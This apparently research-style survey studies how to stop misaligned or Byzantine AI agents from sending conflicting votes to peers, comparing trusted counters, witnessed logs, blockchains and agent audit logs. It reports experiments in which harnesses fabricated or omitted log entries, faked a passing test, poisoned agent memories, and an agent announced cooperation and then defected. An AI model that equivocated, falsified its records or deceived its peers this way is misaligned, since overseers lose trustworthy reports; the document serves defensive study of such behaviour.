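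A deposit deters E only if E expects to lose more than it can gain. E can equivocate many times before anyone compares its statements, but it loses the deposit only once. Ruffing and colleagues illustrate this with a bus company whose buses are offline during the day. A passenger could spend the same money on several buses, but the company compares records every night and then bars any cheats, so a penalty of at least the price of a day ticket seems reasonable to them. Similarly, if the five agents forwarded E's assertions to the beneficiary every hour, the deposit would have to exceed everything E could gain in an hour from all the groups in which it uses that deposit.

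Even a large deposit may not deter a key thief or a misaligned agent. Tomescu and Devadas note that someone who steals the key to harm its owner has a reason to equivocate. A misaligned agent poses a similar problem because the deposit belongs to its company, and the agent may not care about the money. The deposit does give the company a good reason to supervise the agent, and it could compensate the other companies if they were named as beneficiaries.

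Ruffing and colleagues consider trusted hardware stronger protection because it prevents equivocation outright, but they think it requires a much stronger assumption. They acknowledge that their security proof does not cover using the same key for assertions and ordinary Bitcoin signatures, although they are confident that this is safe in practice. On chains that run programs, the agents can avoid the special signatures, because a program can hold E's deposit and pay it to anyone who submits two conflicting votes with E's ordinary signature.

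### Finality in late 2026

How long agents would have to wait depends on the chain.

| Chain | New block | Time until an entry counts as final | Attackers tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 10 minutes on average | About an hour, by the six-block convention | Less than half of the computing power |
| Ethereum | 12 seconds | 12.8 minutes at least, 16 on average | Less than a third of the stake |
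| Solana | 0.2 seconds | About 0.15 seconds (target) | 20% of the stake, plus another 20% offline |

Bitcoin never reaches strict finality. Ben Edgington, who coordinates the work on faster finality for Ethereum, points out that a powerful enough attacker can always rebuild a proof-of-work chain. Ethereum reaches finality after two rounds of voting, each lasting 32 blocks at 12 seconds per block, so it takes at least 768 seconds. A transaction that arrives at a random moment waits another half a round on average. The system has to collect well over 600,000 votes in each round.

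A new rule lets Ethereum's users confirm a block in about 13 seconds when the network is running smoothly. The rule does not tolerate network delays and falls back to full finality when the network has trouble, so agents who rely on it would sometimes have to wait about 15 minutes. The payments company Circle handles the same problem by offering a standard transfer, which waits about 15 minutes for finality, and a fast one, which waits for two blocks. Circle charges a fee for fast transfers and limits the total amount in transit. Agents could likewise release small payments after the quick confirmation and hold large ones until finality.

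Edgington aims to cut finality to about ten seconds. One option is to vote only once, which would nearly halve the time but reduce the hostile stake that Ethereum can tolerate from 33% to perhaps 17 or 20%. The first step of his plan is a candidate for an upgrade that will probably come in 2027. As of late November, even an earlier upgrade, Glamsterdam, had no date for the main network, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026).

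Solana is already much faster. It switched to a new voting protocol on 21 October 2026, and Solana Foundation's *Alpenglow* (2026) gives a target finality time of about 150 milliseconds, down from 12.8 seconds. According to Chainstack, a company that provides access to blockchains, this figure applies to validators that receive the votes directly. Other readers learn the result from a later block, which can add about 200 milliseconds. Chainstack advises treating the numbers as targets until someone measures them on the main network. If Solana meets them, a vote could be final in under half a second, faster than with public witnesses and about as fast as with the smartcards that Levin and colleagues tested.

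### What the agents have to trust

On Bitcoin, the agents must trust that attackers control less than half of the computing power. An attacker with share m who is one block behind catches up with probability m/(1 − m), and each further block multiplies the chance by the same ratio. From six blocks behind, an attacker with a quarter of the computing power succeeds about 0.14% of the time, and one with 40% succeeds about 9% of the time. Such an attack would be very expensive and makes sense only if the payment is worth more than the cost.

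Accidents have caused more trouble so far. Tomescu and Devadas list three occasions, in 2010, 2013 and 2015, when Bitcoin split into two branches long enough to undo transactions that users had considered confirmed. During the 2013 split, a user spent the same money twice at an exchange and then returned it. In 2015, some miners spent more than an hour extending blocks they had not checked, and lost over $50,000 in rewards. Catena clients that keep the last 100 statements can at least notice if one disappears and a different one takes its place, and the two signed transactions then prove that E equivocated.

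Light clients, which download only the headers, are more vulnerable than machines that hold the full blockchain. They cannot check whether a block's transactions are valid, so they rely on the miners to have done so. They also need a source for the newest headers. Tomescu and Devadas propose a network of volunteer servers to supply them, partly because the roughly 5,500 full Bitcoin machines of 2016 did not have enough connections for large numbers of phones. Their prototype did not include this network.

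If an attacker controls C's connection, it can hide the real chain and mine a false one for C alone. With 10% of Bitcoin's computing power, mining each block takes about 100 minutes, so six confirmations take about ten hours. With 1%, six confirmations take about four days. C can protect itself by checking whether blocks arrive much more slowly than the normal ten minutes and by requesting headers from several independent sources, but the prototype does neither.

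Proof of stake offers better protection here, because validators sign their votes. If C's software checks these signatures and hostile validators hold less than a third of the stake, an attacker who isolates C can keep it waiting but cannot give it a false final entry. But C needs a current list of validators, and an agent that has been offline for a long time has to get that list from someone it trusts.

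On Ethereum, attackers would also face slashing. Edgington puts the minimum penalty for finalising two conflicting histories at a third of all staked ether, almost 13 million coins. That makes an attack on the whole chain far more expensive than bribing two or three witnesses. But the agents might not get their payment back, because the penalty does not go to them.

All these chains also depend on digital signatures, whose security has recently become a more serious concern. PYMNTS's *Crypto's AI Security Threat Could Hit Prices Before It Hits Wallets* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency and other government bodies issued a warning on 2 December, and that the industry is racing to protect its cryptography from AI-powered attacks. Roberts (2026) writes in *Bitcoin faces its biggest crisis yet* that the Bitcoin network looks vulnerable for the first time.

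Forged signatures would probably affect the two kinds of chain differently. On Bitcoin, a forger could take over E's Catena log, as a key thief could, but would still need enormous computing power to split it. On a proof-of-stake chain, the votes are signatures, so a forger could fabricate the two-thirds vote needed for finality and show C a history that no validator had voted for.

Finally, an entry has to get onto the chain. Catena's continuation outputs are public, so miners can recognise E's next transaction and leave it out. Peter Todd proposed a similar design that hides a log's next output until it is spent, but needs two transactions per statement. Tomescu and Devadas had seen no such censorship in practice and expected honest miners to include the transaction eventually. For the agents, censorship causes delay rather than a split, but it could silence A, B or C until after a vote's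 deadline.

### Readers who listen and readers who relay

A blockchain's guarantees also depend on what its readers do. *Consensus Under Adversary Majority Done Right* (Sridhar, Tas and colleagues, 2025) addresses an apparent contradiction. Dolev and Strong's signed broadcasts work with any number of dishonest members if messages arrive within a known time, yet other proofs show that no blockchain can tolerate a dishonest majority under seemingly the same conditions. The results differ because Dolev and Strong assumed that everybody takes part from the beginning, whereas a blockchain also has readers who arrive late or only listen.

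Safety means that no two honest readers ever see conflicting lists, and liveness means that every valid transaction appears in the list within a certain time. For each property, the table gives the largest share of dishonest validators that a protocol can tolerate, assuming that messages arrive within a known time and honest validators are always online. In the table, 99% means any share below 100%.

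| What readers do | Safety | Liveness |
|---|---|---|
| Stay online and forward validators' messages | 99% | 99% |
| Come and go, but forward messages while online | 99% | 49% |
| The same, with a different protocol | 49% | 99% |
| Only listen | 49% | 49% |

For readers who only listen, other combinations are possible, but the two shares must add up to less than 100%. For example, if a chain with 100 validators keeps running when 40 of them are silent, the other 60 must be able to convince a reader on their own. If those 60 are dishonest, they can simulate two complete runs of the protocol among themselves, one in which E votes "approve" and one in which it votes "reject". They can then show the first to A and the second to C, and both chains will look normal.

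A and C discover the conflict if they are online when the messages are sent and forward what they receive. An agent that starts up later gets both sets of messages at once and cannot tell which arrived first. Dolev and Strong's protocol uses that information to reject late messages.

Many AI agents would be readers of the weaker kind, since a company may start one for a single task and then shut it down. A light client that only fetches headers is another example. The five agents could do better by staying online and relaying the validators' messages to each other. But if they can reach each other within a known time, they can also run the signed broadcasts themselves, without a blockchain.

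Sridhar and colleagues found that when delays have no known limit, the readers' behaviour does not affect the shares of dishonest validators a protocol can tolerate. Ethereum's finality and Solana's new protocol are designed for this situation. Agents on an unreliable network therefore cannot raise that tolerance by relaying messages, and have to rely on enough validators being honest.

### A chain run by the agents' own companies

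The five companies could set up a private blockchain with one validator each. It would have no public fees, and five machines can exchange votes much faster than hundreds of thousands can. The companies would also avoid publishing anything about their agents' decisions.

However, such a chain runs a Byzantine agreement protocol among its own validators, so it needs 3f + 1 validators to tolerate f dishonest ones when message delays have no known limit. Five validators tolerate one dishonest company, and the companies would need seven to tolerate two.

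Replacing the votes with proof of work would be worse. If all five companies had equal computing power, two dishonest ones would have 40% of the total and could catch up from six blocks behind about 9% of the time. An outsider could also rent more computers than all five companies own.

A private chain makes sense if the companies trust each other more than they trust the agents. As with witnesses, they can keep the validators out of the agents' reach. The chain then tolerates two misaligned agents as long as no more than one of the five companies' validators is compromised. Companies that cannot accept that condition would have to add at least two outside validators, or anchor the private chain to a public one and wait for the anchor before releasing a payment.

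## Logs built to record what AI agents do

A company that runs an AI agent may want to show the agent's owner or an auditor what the agent did. The payment vote instead requires keeping an agent from telling its peers different things. The two tasks are easy to confuse because both use Merkle trees, signatures and witnesses. But if E sends "approve" to A and B and "reject" to C, a log that records both messages correctly would fully satisfy an auditor and still leave the group split.

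To prevent the split, the agents must also agree that only one vote counts under number 7, check the log before they act, and know that the others are reading the same log. Most designers of agent logs have intended them for auditors.

### Six designs from 2026

In *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), the services that an agent calls write the record. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) and *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describe recording the agent's actions on the operator's side, while *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes keeping the log on the user's computer. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) specifies a log of agents' identities, and *The Agent Record* (2026) describes a registry with a separate log for each agent.

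The last two are internet drafts. Anyone can submit one to the IETF, so an individual draft has no official status as a standard, and it expires after six months unless its author renews it. Hood's May version has an expiry date of 27 November 2026.

| Design | What it logs | Who signs | Protection against split views | Delay | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figuera | Calls that services received | The service called | Witnesses | 0.45 ms to create a receipt | Working code, but no service has adopted it |
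| Seyedkazemi Ardebili | Whole runs, including model calls, tool calls and approvals | Holder of the customer's key | Witnesses for each customer's log | 99% of uploads within 26.8 s under load | Experimental |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Actions with their approvals, results and delegations | The recorder's blockchain account | Anchoring | 48 µs per event | Prototype, tried on a test network |
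| Zhang | Actions that agents report | The logging program | None yet | 0.7 to 1.3 ms per action | Open-source prototype |
| Hood | Creation, suspension and withdrawal of identities | The platform that issues the identity | Monitors, with witness rules to follow | Not measured | Draft |
| *The Agent Record* | An agent's events and hashes of its stored memory | The registry, and the agent for some entries | Witnesses | New checkpoint every 5 minutes | Draft; in use for over 600 agents |

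The shortest times cover only local computing. Figuera's test replaced the public log with a stand-in inside the same program. Bindschaedler and colleagues timed the preparation of a blockchain transaction, but not its confirmation. The agents in the payment vote would have to wait for the steps these tests left out.

### What a log cannot show

An agent or its operator can leave an action out of a log, and no proof about the log's contents will reveal the omission. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives the example of a fictional firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log for March is signed and hash-chained, and it passes every check, but it lists only three emails with attachments, while the firm's mail gateway delivered four.

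Zhao and colleagues then prove the limit by comparing two possible versions of March. In one, the agent sent only approved emails and logged them all. In the other, it also sent an unapproved email and did not log it. The log, its signatures and any checkpoints held by outsiders are identical in both. A rule that uses only this material must give the same result both times, so it can never safely confirm the firm's claim. Witnesses cannot change this, because they sign only what the operator submits.

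An auditor can disprove the claim that every email an agent sent was approved by finding one email that the agent demonstrably sent and that has no approval in a complete record of approvals. Confirming the claim is much harder, because the auditor needs a second record of sent emails from someone the agent and its operator do not control, and a reason to believe that no email can bypass that record.

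Zhao and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while an outside log flagged all 28. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Hearsay*. They used the coding assistant aider and added a hash chain to the record written by its harness, the software that calls the model, runs tools for it and logs each run. They then altered the harness to write false entries during the run. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not produced.

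The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. It had to, because the harness computed it over its own false record, and a hash chain detects only changes made afterward.

To build the outside log, Dai and colleagues used a proxy between the harness and the model to store every request and reply. They also logged every process that started and every file that changed. A program then compared the outside log with the harness's record. It reported an omission when the record lacked something in the outside log, and a fabrication or an alteration when the record held something with no match there.

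Dai and colleagues call this their easiest test, since they knew in advance what was false. In a harder one, they fixed the comparison rules before collecting 84 new runs driven by GPT-5.5. The program found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. It also found gaps that nobody had introduced deliberately. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, produced records with missing tool calls in 19 of its 28 runs in this set. When the model sent several calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

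An outside log can also contain false entries. In another experiment, the researchers had a harness change a failed test result to a pass before the model received it, so the false result entered the log of the model's traffic. They had logged the test program's exit code separately, and from it they could detect the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. Whoever runs the outside log could also rewrite it. To check their log, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched it.

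None of the six designs fully solves this problem. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not a goal of their design, and suggest that a trusted execution environment could later make the recorder harder to bypass. That would bring back the hardware that software logs were meant to replace. In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's tests, NovaFabric captured every expected model call, but only about 65% of the kinds of evidence that the test scenarios had declared. Zhang's program records what the agent reports having done, including the exit code, and does not run the agent's commands itself.

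Omissions matter much less for the payment vote. If A, B and C ignore any vote that arrives without an inclusion proof, E gains nothing by keeping a vote out of the log. But an email takes effect whether or not anyone logs it. Zhao and colleagues' example includes a similar safeguard for the audit log, in which the mail gateway would check for an approval before delivering the email. The bank could likewise refuse any payment instruction that is not in the agents' log.

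### Receipts signed by the receiver

Figuera's answer to dishonest records is to take the writing away from the agent and its operator. The protocol, called Sello, works like this:

1. The agent presents an authorisation token when it calls a service. The token contains its owner's public encryption key, and the issuer's signature on the token prevents the agent from substituting another key.
2. The service carries out the request or refuses it.
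3. The service writes a receipt with the time, the result, and hashes of what it received and returned. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it.
4. It signs the encrypted receipt with its own key and submits it to a public log whose checkpoints witnesses cosign.
5. The owner later searches the log for receipts that carry the hash of the token, checks the proofs and signatures, and decrypts the contents.

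If the bank issued such receipts, the five companies could find out what their agents had told the bank even if the agents' own records were false. A receipt is 467 bytes and takes the owner about 0.28 milliseconds to check.

The owner can still miss some of what the agent did. An agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves no receipt. A log operator can also return ten receipts when there are twenty, and all ten will pass every check. Figuera suggests reading the whole log, sending receipts to several logs, or having the operator sign a statement that the search result is complete. The biggest obstacle is that services have no reason to issue receipts, though Figuera hopes that regulation or payment systems will give them one.

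A and C would each sign a receipt for what they had received from E and encrypt it to E's owner. E's company could then discover that E had equivocated, but A and C could not read each other's receipts. The receipts also lack E's signature on the vote, so if C produced one for "reject", A could not tell whether E had sent that vote or C had made it up.

To use receipts for the vote, the agents would have to require E to sign its vote, let all five read the receipts, and wait for enough matching receipts before acting. The receipts would then serve the same purpose as the signed echoes in echo broadcast. If only the agents themselves issued them, the group would again need seven members to tolerate two dishonest ones.

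Waiting would also change how Sello works. Figuera recommends that services answer the agent immediately and submit the receipt in the background, so that logging adds no delay. The bank might therefore have paid before the receipt appeared in the log.

### Two histories of one agent

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested directly whether readers could detect a split view of an agent's log. Their recorder links each event to the previous one by its hash and collects the events into batches, which they call epochs. It then computes

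R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1})

where M_t is the Merkle root of batch t, R_{t−1} is the value for the previous batch, and H is the hash function. Only R_t and a link to its predecessor go onto the blockchain.

The researchers split a log of 10,000 events at ten different points and continued each copy separately. Hash chains and Merkle trees detected none of the ten forks, because both branches of each fork were valid. The researchers detected all ten by comparing the branches with the values anchored on a blockchain. The test assumes that readers know which blockchain account and contract belong to the recorder. Otherwise, an operator could anchor each branch under a different account.

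Anchoring is cheap on a secondary chain that settles its transactions on Ethereum. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured how much gas, Ethereum's unit for computing work, 100 test transactions used. Using assumed prices for gas and ether, they estimated that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on such a chain and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. With batches of that size and one event per second, an intruder who took over the machine could falsify up to 100 seconds of events that the recorder had not yet anchored. Batches of ten would shorten this to ten seconds and raise the cost to $22.95.

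Zhang's log has no such protection yet. In one test, Zhang changed an entry directly in the database, and the entry's inclusion proof failed. But a user with full control of the computer can rebuild the tree with new proofs, and nothing on the machine will show that an older tree existed. The program can export signed checkpoints, so somebody else could keep them for comparison, but Zhang leaves that service to future work.

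NovaFabric uses witnesses to stop an operator from showing two auditors different histories. But its log contains the seals of entire runs, so a recipient could not use it to look up a single vote. If E cast two votes in the same run, the witnesses would cosign a log that covered both. Seyedkazemi Ardebili warns that whoever holds a customer's signing key can seal a false record, and no later check will detect it.

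The log in Hood's draft records only events such as the suspension of an agent's identity, not the agent's statements. The platform that issues the identity runs the log and signs the entries, and nobody else may submit any. Hood therefore promises that an agent cannot forge its own audit trail. The log could help A check that E's identity is still valid. The procedure for issuing an identity seems to need revision, though, because two of its steps each require the other to come first. The log entry must contain the agent's identifier, which is a hash of its identity document, but the platform must put the receipt for that entry into the document before computing the hash.

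*The Agent Record* gives the most detailed rules for witnesses. Witnesses fetch the registry's checkpoints themselves and publish their countersignatures where the registry cannot alter them. Readers must not rely on a witness's countersignature on the first checkpoint that witness has seen for a log, and they must treat a witness's refusal to countersign as evidence against the checkpoint.

The rule about first checkpoints only partly addresses the problem of witnesses that lose their records, because it would delay a dishonest registry by just one interval. A witness's first countersignature after a restart does not count, but five minutes later the witness can truthfully confirm that the registry's next checkpoint extends the first, even if both belong to a false version of the log.

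A reader also needs only one witness whose key it already has, so the registry could still show A and C different versions of the log if they relied on different witnesses. To prevent this, the agents would have to agree on a list of witnesses and a large enough quorum.

The software is also new. Two outside reviewers each found a case in which the checking program accepted a signature based on a key taken from the file it was checking. The maintainers later found that the program could be made to accept forged proofs for logs with more than 2³² entries. They fixed these faults, but as of August nobody had independently written a second checking program from the draft.

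### Adapting the logs to the payment vote

None of the six designs requires an agent to wait for a log entry before acting on another agent's statement, so none of them prevents equivocation between peers as it stands. *The Agent Record* and *Agent Flight Recorder* come closest because they let outsiders detect a fork in a single agent's history.

In *The Agent Record*, an agent can sign an entry that contains its own name, a label and the hash of some outside content. The payment vote needs almost exactly this entry, with "7" as the label and the vote as the hashed content. The agents would also have to count only the first entry with a given label, read E's log up to that entry, and refuse any vote without a quorum of countersignatures. With checkpoints and witness visits each five minutes apart, the proof could take up to ten minutes. The witnesses discussed earlier can respond within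 a second, so the registry could shorten this wait considerably.

Bindschaedler and colleagues set a similar rule for whoever checks the anchored values. If one account anchors two values under the same batch number, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misbehaviour. E could therefore put each vote in its own batch and use the batch number as the statement number. At the prices Bindschaedler and colleagues assume, a vote would cost about a quarter of a cent on the secondary chain and $6.89 on Ethereum. The others would have to know E's account beforehand, apply the rule themselves and wait until the entry was final.

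Zhang compares the logging program to attested append-only memory, the trusted module that Chun and colleagues proposed in 2007. The comparison fits if E's company is honest and only the agent is misaligned, because the program runs outside the agent's control. A, B and C could require the program's signed proof for entry 7 before they count E's vote. The program takes about 1.3 milliseconds per entry, which would make it roughly a hundred times as fast as the smartcards that Levin and colleagues tested. But E's company could rebuild the log, so the other companies would need witnesses or anchoring to rely on it.

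NovaFabric would need the most fundamental change. Its recording must never delay or stop the agent, so it drops or summarises events when local storage fills up. That is reasonable for an audit log, where a partial record is better than a broken service, but a voting log must hold back each vote until its entry is safely in the log.

The companies also have to decide who runs the log. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. One organisation may govern all the agents, several may share an environment under agreed rules, or agents may meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. The five companies are in the second setting, where no organisation controls the whole system. If each kept a private audit log, A's company would depend on E's company for E's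 record of events. A shared log with outside witnesses would give all five the same evidence about the votes, under rules agreed beforehand.

Each company would still benefit from its own audit log. If A and C find two votes signed by E, they know that somebody used E's key twice, but not whether the model produced both votes or the harness altered one before sending it. An outside log like the one Dai and colleagues built would help E's company find out, because it would contain the model's original replies.

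## A group decision by AI agents over each channel

Comparing the channels requires a counting rule that works even when votes arrive late. Suppose each agent decides to release the payment as soon as it has three approvals under statement number 7, and to refuse it as soon as it has three rejections. As before, A and D approve, B and C reject, and E tries to send "approve" to A and B and "reject" to C. Three approvals and three rejections make six votes, but there are only five agents, so two honest agents can reach opposite results only if someone's vote is counted both ways, which the channel has to prevent.

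### One vote over five channels

With trusted counters, A counts E's vote as soon as it arrives with an attestation for number 7. E can still withhold the vote from C, but A can forward it. Only D's and E's chips matter here, but nobody knows in advance which agents are misaligned, so the companies have to trust the makers of all five chips.

If the agents accept promises, A counts E's vote when it arrives with the log operator's signature. A cannot check whether the operator has also signed a different vote 7 from E. By the time C looks in the log for the version it received, the money has gone.

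With gossip, A waits for a checkpoint that covers E's vote and checks that the log contains no earlier vote 7 from E. It then forwards the checkpoint to the others and waits to see whether a conflicting one arrives. Like CTng's monitors, it waits twice the longest message delay, which is 20 seconds if messages take at most ten. Even an operator that sides with D and E cannot split the group, as long as messages between honest agents arrive in time.

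With a witnessed log, A instead waits for cosignatures from three of four witnesses, and a late message only makes it wait longer. On a blockchain that rejects a second vote 7, A only has to wait until E's vote is final.

| Channel | What A waits for | How D and E could still split the group | Delay | Who must be honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted counter | An attestation for number 7 | With a broken chip or a leaked key | Just under half a second, plus network time | The chip makers |
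| Log with promises | The operator's signed promise | With the operator's help, or through its mistake | Under a second | The operator |
| Log with gossip | An inclusion proof, a search for earlier votes, and 20 seconds without a conflict | With the operator's help and a late message | About 21 seconds | The operator, unless all messages arrive in time |
| Witnessed log | An inclusion proof, the same search, and three of four cosignatures | With the help of the operator and two witnesses | Up to about 2 seconds | The operator, or three of the four witnesses |
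| Blockchain | Finality | With over 20% of the stake on Solana, a third on Ethereum, or half the computing power on Bitcoin | Under half a second (Solana's target), 16 minutes (Ethereum), an hour (Bitcoin) | The holders of the remaining stake or computing power |

The bank can check most of this evidence itself. Three signed approvals with their proofs are convincing no matter who delivers them, so the bank does not need matching instructions from three agents. Gossip is the exception. A cannot prove to the bank that it heard no objection, so the bank would have to join the gossip and wait too.

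### Choosing by deadline

Trusted counters seem the best choice for decisions needed in under a second. They don't require any outside party to be online, and even the smartcards from 2009 were just fast enough. Solana would be about as fast without special hardware, if it meets its targets. Promises are also fast enough, but they suit only steps the agents can undo, or groups that fully trust the operator.

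Language models rarely decide that quickly, though. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou et al., 2026) tested teams of four gpt-6.1-sol agents on puzzles in which each agent did part of the work and passed on the rest. A puzzle took 45 seconds and about three steps on average, or roughly 15 seconds per step, while signing and checking the messages took milliseconds. A limit of one second therefore makes sense only if the models have decided beforehand or ordinary code casts the vote. If a model needs 15 seconds to decide, it makes little difference whether the evidence takes half a second or two seconds to arrive.

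For decisions that must be made within a minute, the witnessed log looks best. It leaves the models most of the minute, and it stays safe even when messages arrive late. The companies would have to run the witnesses or pay for them, since the free public ones offer few guarantees. Companies that cannot find four independent witnesses but have reliable connections could use gossip, or Dolev and Strong's signed broadcasts, which take 30 seconds and need no log.

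When the agents have a day to decide, every channel is fast enough, so the companies can choose the one they trust most. Ethereum and Bitcoin suit large payments between companies that cannot agree on an operator or a set of witnesses. Anchoring a log every six hours costs less, but the agents wait about four hours on average. The extra time makes a log's promise to include an entry safer only if the agents use it to find the entry and compare checkpoints before they pay.

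### Agreement among models that cannot equivocate

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested how well language models agree when equivocation is impossible. Their simulator delivered every message and made each agent send the same one to all the others. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents had to settle on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with a random number and had no reason to prefer any result. In every round, it sent the others a proposal with a short justification, read theirs, and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

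A run counted as valid consensus if all honest agents ended with the same number and one of them had started with it. Across 600 runs without any Byzantine agents, the groups reached valid consensus 41.6% of the time.

| Runs without Byzantine agents | Valid consensus |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, with a prompt that says Byzantine agents may exist | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, with a prompt that does not mention them | 75.4% |
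| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |

The researchers then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones running on Qwen3-14B. Even one Byzantine agent sharply reduced the success rate. Groups that failed mostly ran out of time and seldom settled on a wrong number. The timeouts were partly due to the stopping rule, which requires two thirds of the agents to vote to stop. With three or four Byzantine agents, that takes eight votes, as many as there are honest agents, so one honest agent that doesn't vote to stop can keep the game going.

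A better channel would not have helped these groups, because every agent already saw the same list of proposals. One line of code that picks the middle number would have given them all the same result after the first round, though that result would not always have counted as valid, since the number might have come from a Byzantine agent. The models had to find such a rule by talking to each other, and they often failed to.

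Berdoz and colleagues point out that they tested only one Byzantine strategy and two sizes of one model family. Both models are also small and were already old by late 2026. Newer models seem to cooperate much better. Laws and colleagues tested teams of agents on puzzles that require combining facts no single agent has. Teams running on gpt-6.1-sol solved 91% of the puzzles, compared with 38% for the smaller Qwen3.8-27B.

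The channel's delay also matters more in long discussions. If every round had to go through the channel before the next could start, 50 rounds would add under two minutes on a witnessed log, about 17 minutes with gossip, 13 hours on Ethereum and two days on Bitcoin. It would be better to let the models discuss over ordinary connections and send only the final votes through the channel.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, used code to filter the proposals before each model saw them. They ran a similar number game with 15 honest agents on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, and a growing number of Byzantine agents that pushed towards high or low numbers. The filter removed the B highest and B lowest proposals, where B was the number of Byzantine agents. In theory, a suitable protocol can reach agreement in this setting with up to seven Byzantine agents. The models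 often failed with just two when there was no filter, but agreed in nearly every run with it.

The filter helped even when there were no Byzantine agents. When Anand and Pappas set it to expect six, agreement rose from 60% to 100% over ten runs each. At that setting, the filter leaves only two or three numbers from the middle of the list, which makes the model's task very easy. They did not tell the Byzantine agents about the filter, and they note that a cleverer adversary could evade it by proposing numbers within the honest range.

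### Experiments that allow equivocation

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explicitly allows an adversary to send different messages to different neighbours. In its method, each agent uses its own model to score the answers it receives, discards some of those that score below its own answer, and revises its answer. The paper compares this method with an earlier one that relies on the confidence each sender reports.

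In the hardest test, four agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and three adversaries worked on competition mathematics. After six rounds, the majority answer was right for 93.3% of the problems with the new method and 10% with the old one. The adversaries repeated answers from a weaker model and claimed complete confidence in them, but they did not equivocate.

The earlier method comes from *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which reported that groups of language models could tolerate six malicious members out of seven on school mathematics. This does not refute the n > 3f limit, because an honest agent can work out a sum for itself whatever the others say, but cannot work out how E voted. Lee and colleagues also object that the method assumes malicious agents report their confidence honestly, and that the original test used only ten hand-picked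 problems.

For the same reason, equivocation probably matters less in mathematics than in a payment vote. It could still help an adversary that sends each agent the wrong answer that agent is most likely to believe, but Lee and colleagues did not test this.

Other experiments leave the same gap. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) inserted advertisements into answers, changed numbers at random, and had dishonest judges give these answers full marks. Laws and colleagues ran 13 kinds of attack, none of which forked a task's history. In their system, agents sign each step together with a hash of the previous one, so an auditor who obtains both branches of a fork can prove who created it. Laws and colleagues say that this detects forks but does not prevent them.

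The closest test of equivocation used a simulated robot fleet, not language models. In *Governed Caste Reassignment in Heterogeneous Swarms*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) ran each member of the fleet as a separate program on one computer and had one of them equivocate. In a fleet of n members, up to f of them dishonest, a record counted only after ⌈(n + f + 1)/2⌉ members had acknowledged it, the same threshold Bracha's protocol uses for echoes. All honest members detected the equivocation and kept the same records. The design needs n > 3f, so a fleet of five could tolerate only one dishonest member.

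Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the same group of language-model agents with and without equivocation. In the pseudocode for the number game by Berdoz and colleagues, agents already address a separate message to each recipient, so to make this comparison a researcher would only have to let the Byzantine agents put different numbers in those messages.

### Harm without equivocation

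D and E can do a lot of damage by telling everybody the same lie. *PropGuard* (2026) describes a group of eight agents that had to decide whether light fixtures are fixed assets, which they are. An attacker had planted false information in the memories of three agents, which then argued for "no". After one round of discussion, the group voted five to three for the wrong answer, so two of the five honest agents had changed sides. In the payment vote, D and E have even less persuading to do, because A already wants to approve.

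A badly chosen voting rule can make it easier for dishonest agents to change a group's decision. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) reports such a flaw in its own protocol, which uses reliable broadcast to prevent equivocation. Of eight honest agents judging a claim, five found the evidence insufficient and three supported the claim. Two Byzantine agents voted with the three, which tied the vote, and the published tie-break rule favoured "support". The protocol then issued a valid certificate for the view that most honest agents had rejected. A four-line code change fixed the flaw by requiring a lead of at least one vote.

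An agent can also send everybody the same statement and then act against it. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had four models play a game in which each announces its move before making it. All four earn 10 points if they all hunt a stag, while anyone who hunts a hare gets 3 points whatever the others do. One player always announced "stag" and then hunted a hare. The share of rounds in which all four cooperated necessarily fell from 77% to zero, since that player never cooperated. Nearly all of the other three players' moves were cooperative in the first round, but only 43% were in the second. A log of the announcements would not have revealed the deception. The vote avoids this problem if the bank acts on the logged votes, because E then cannot announce one thing and do another.

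A missing vote is harder to deal with. If E does not vote, there are two approvals and two rejections, and the payment stays undecided. The agents could set a deadline, but E might then vote at the last moment, so that A counts the vote and C finds it too late. A shared log or a blockchain handles this better than chips do, because the agents can agree to count only votes up to a certain block, or up to the first log entry timestamped after noon, and everyone who reads the same list will count the same votes. The chips' separate counters give the agents no common order. The log's operator can still hold back a vote until the cut-off has passed. With a threshold of three approvals, it could block a payment this way but could not force one through.

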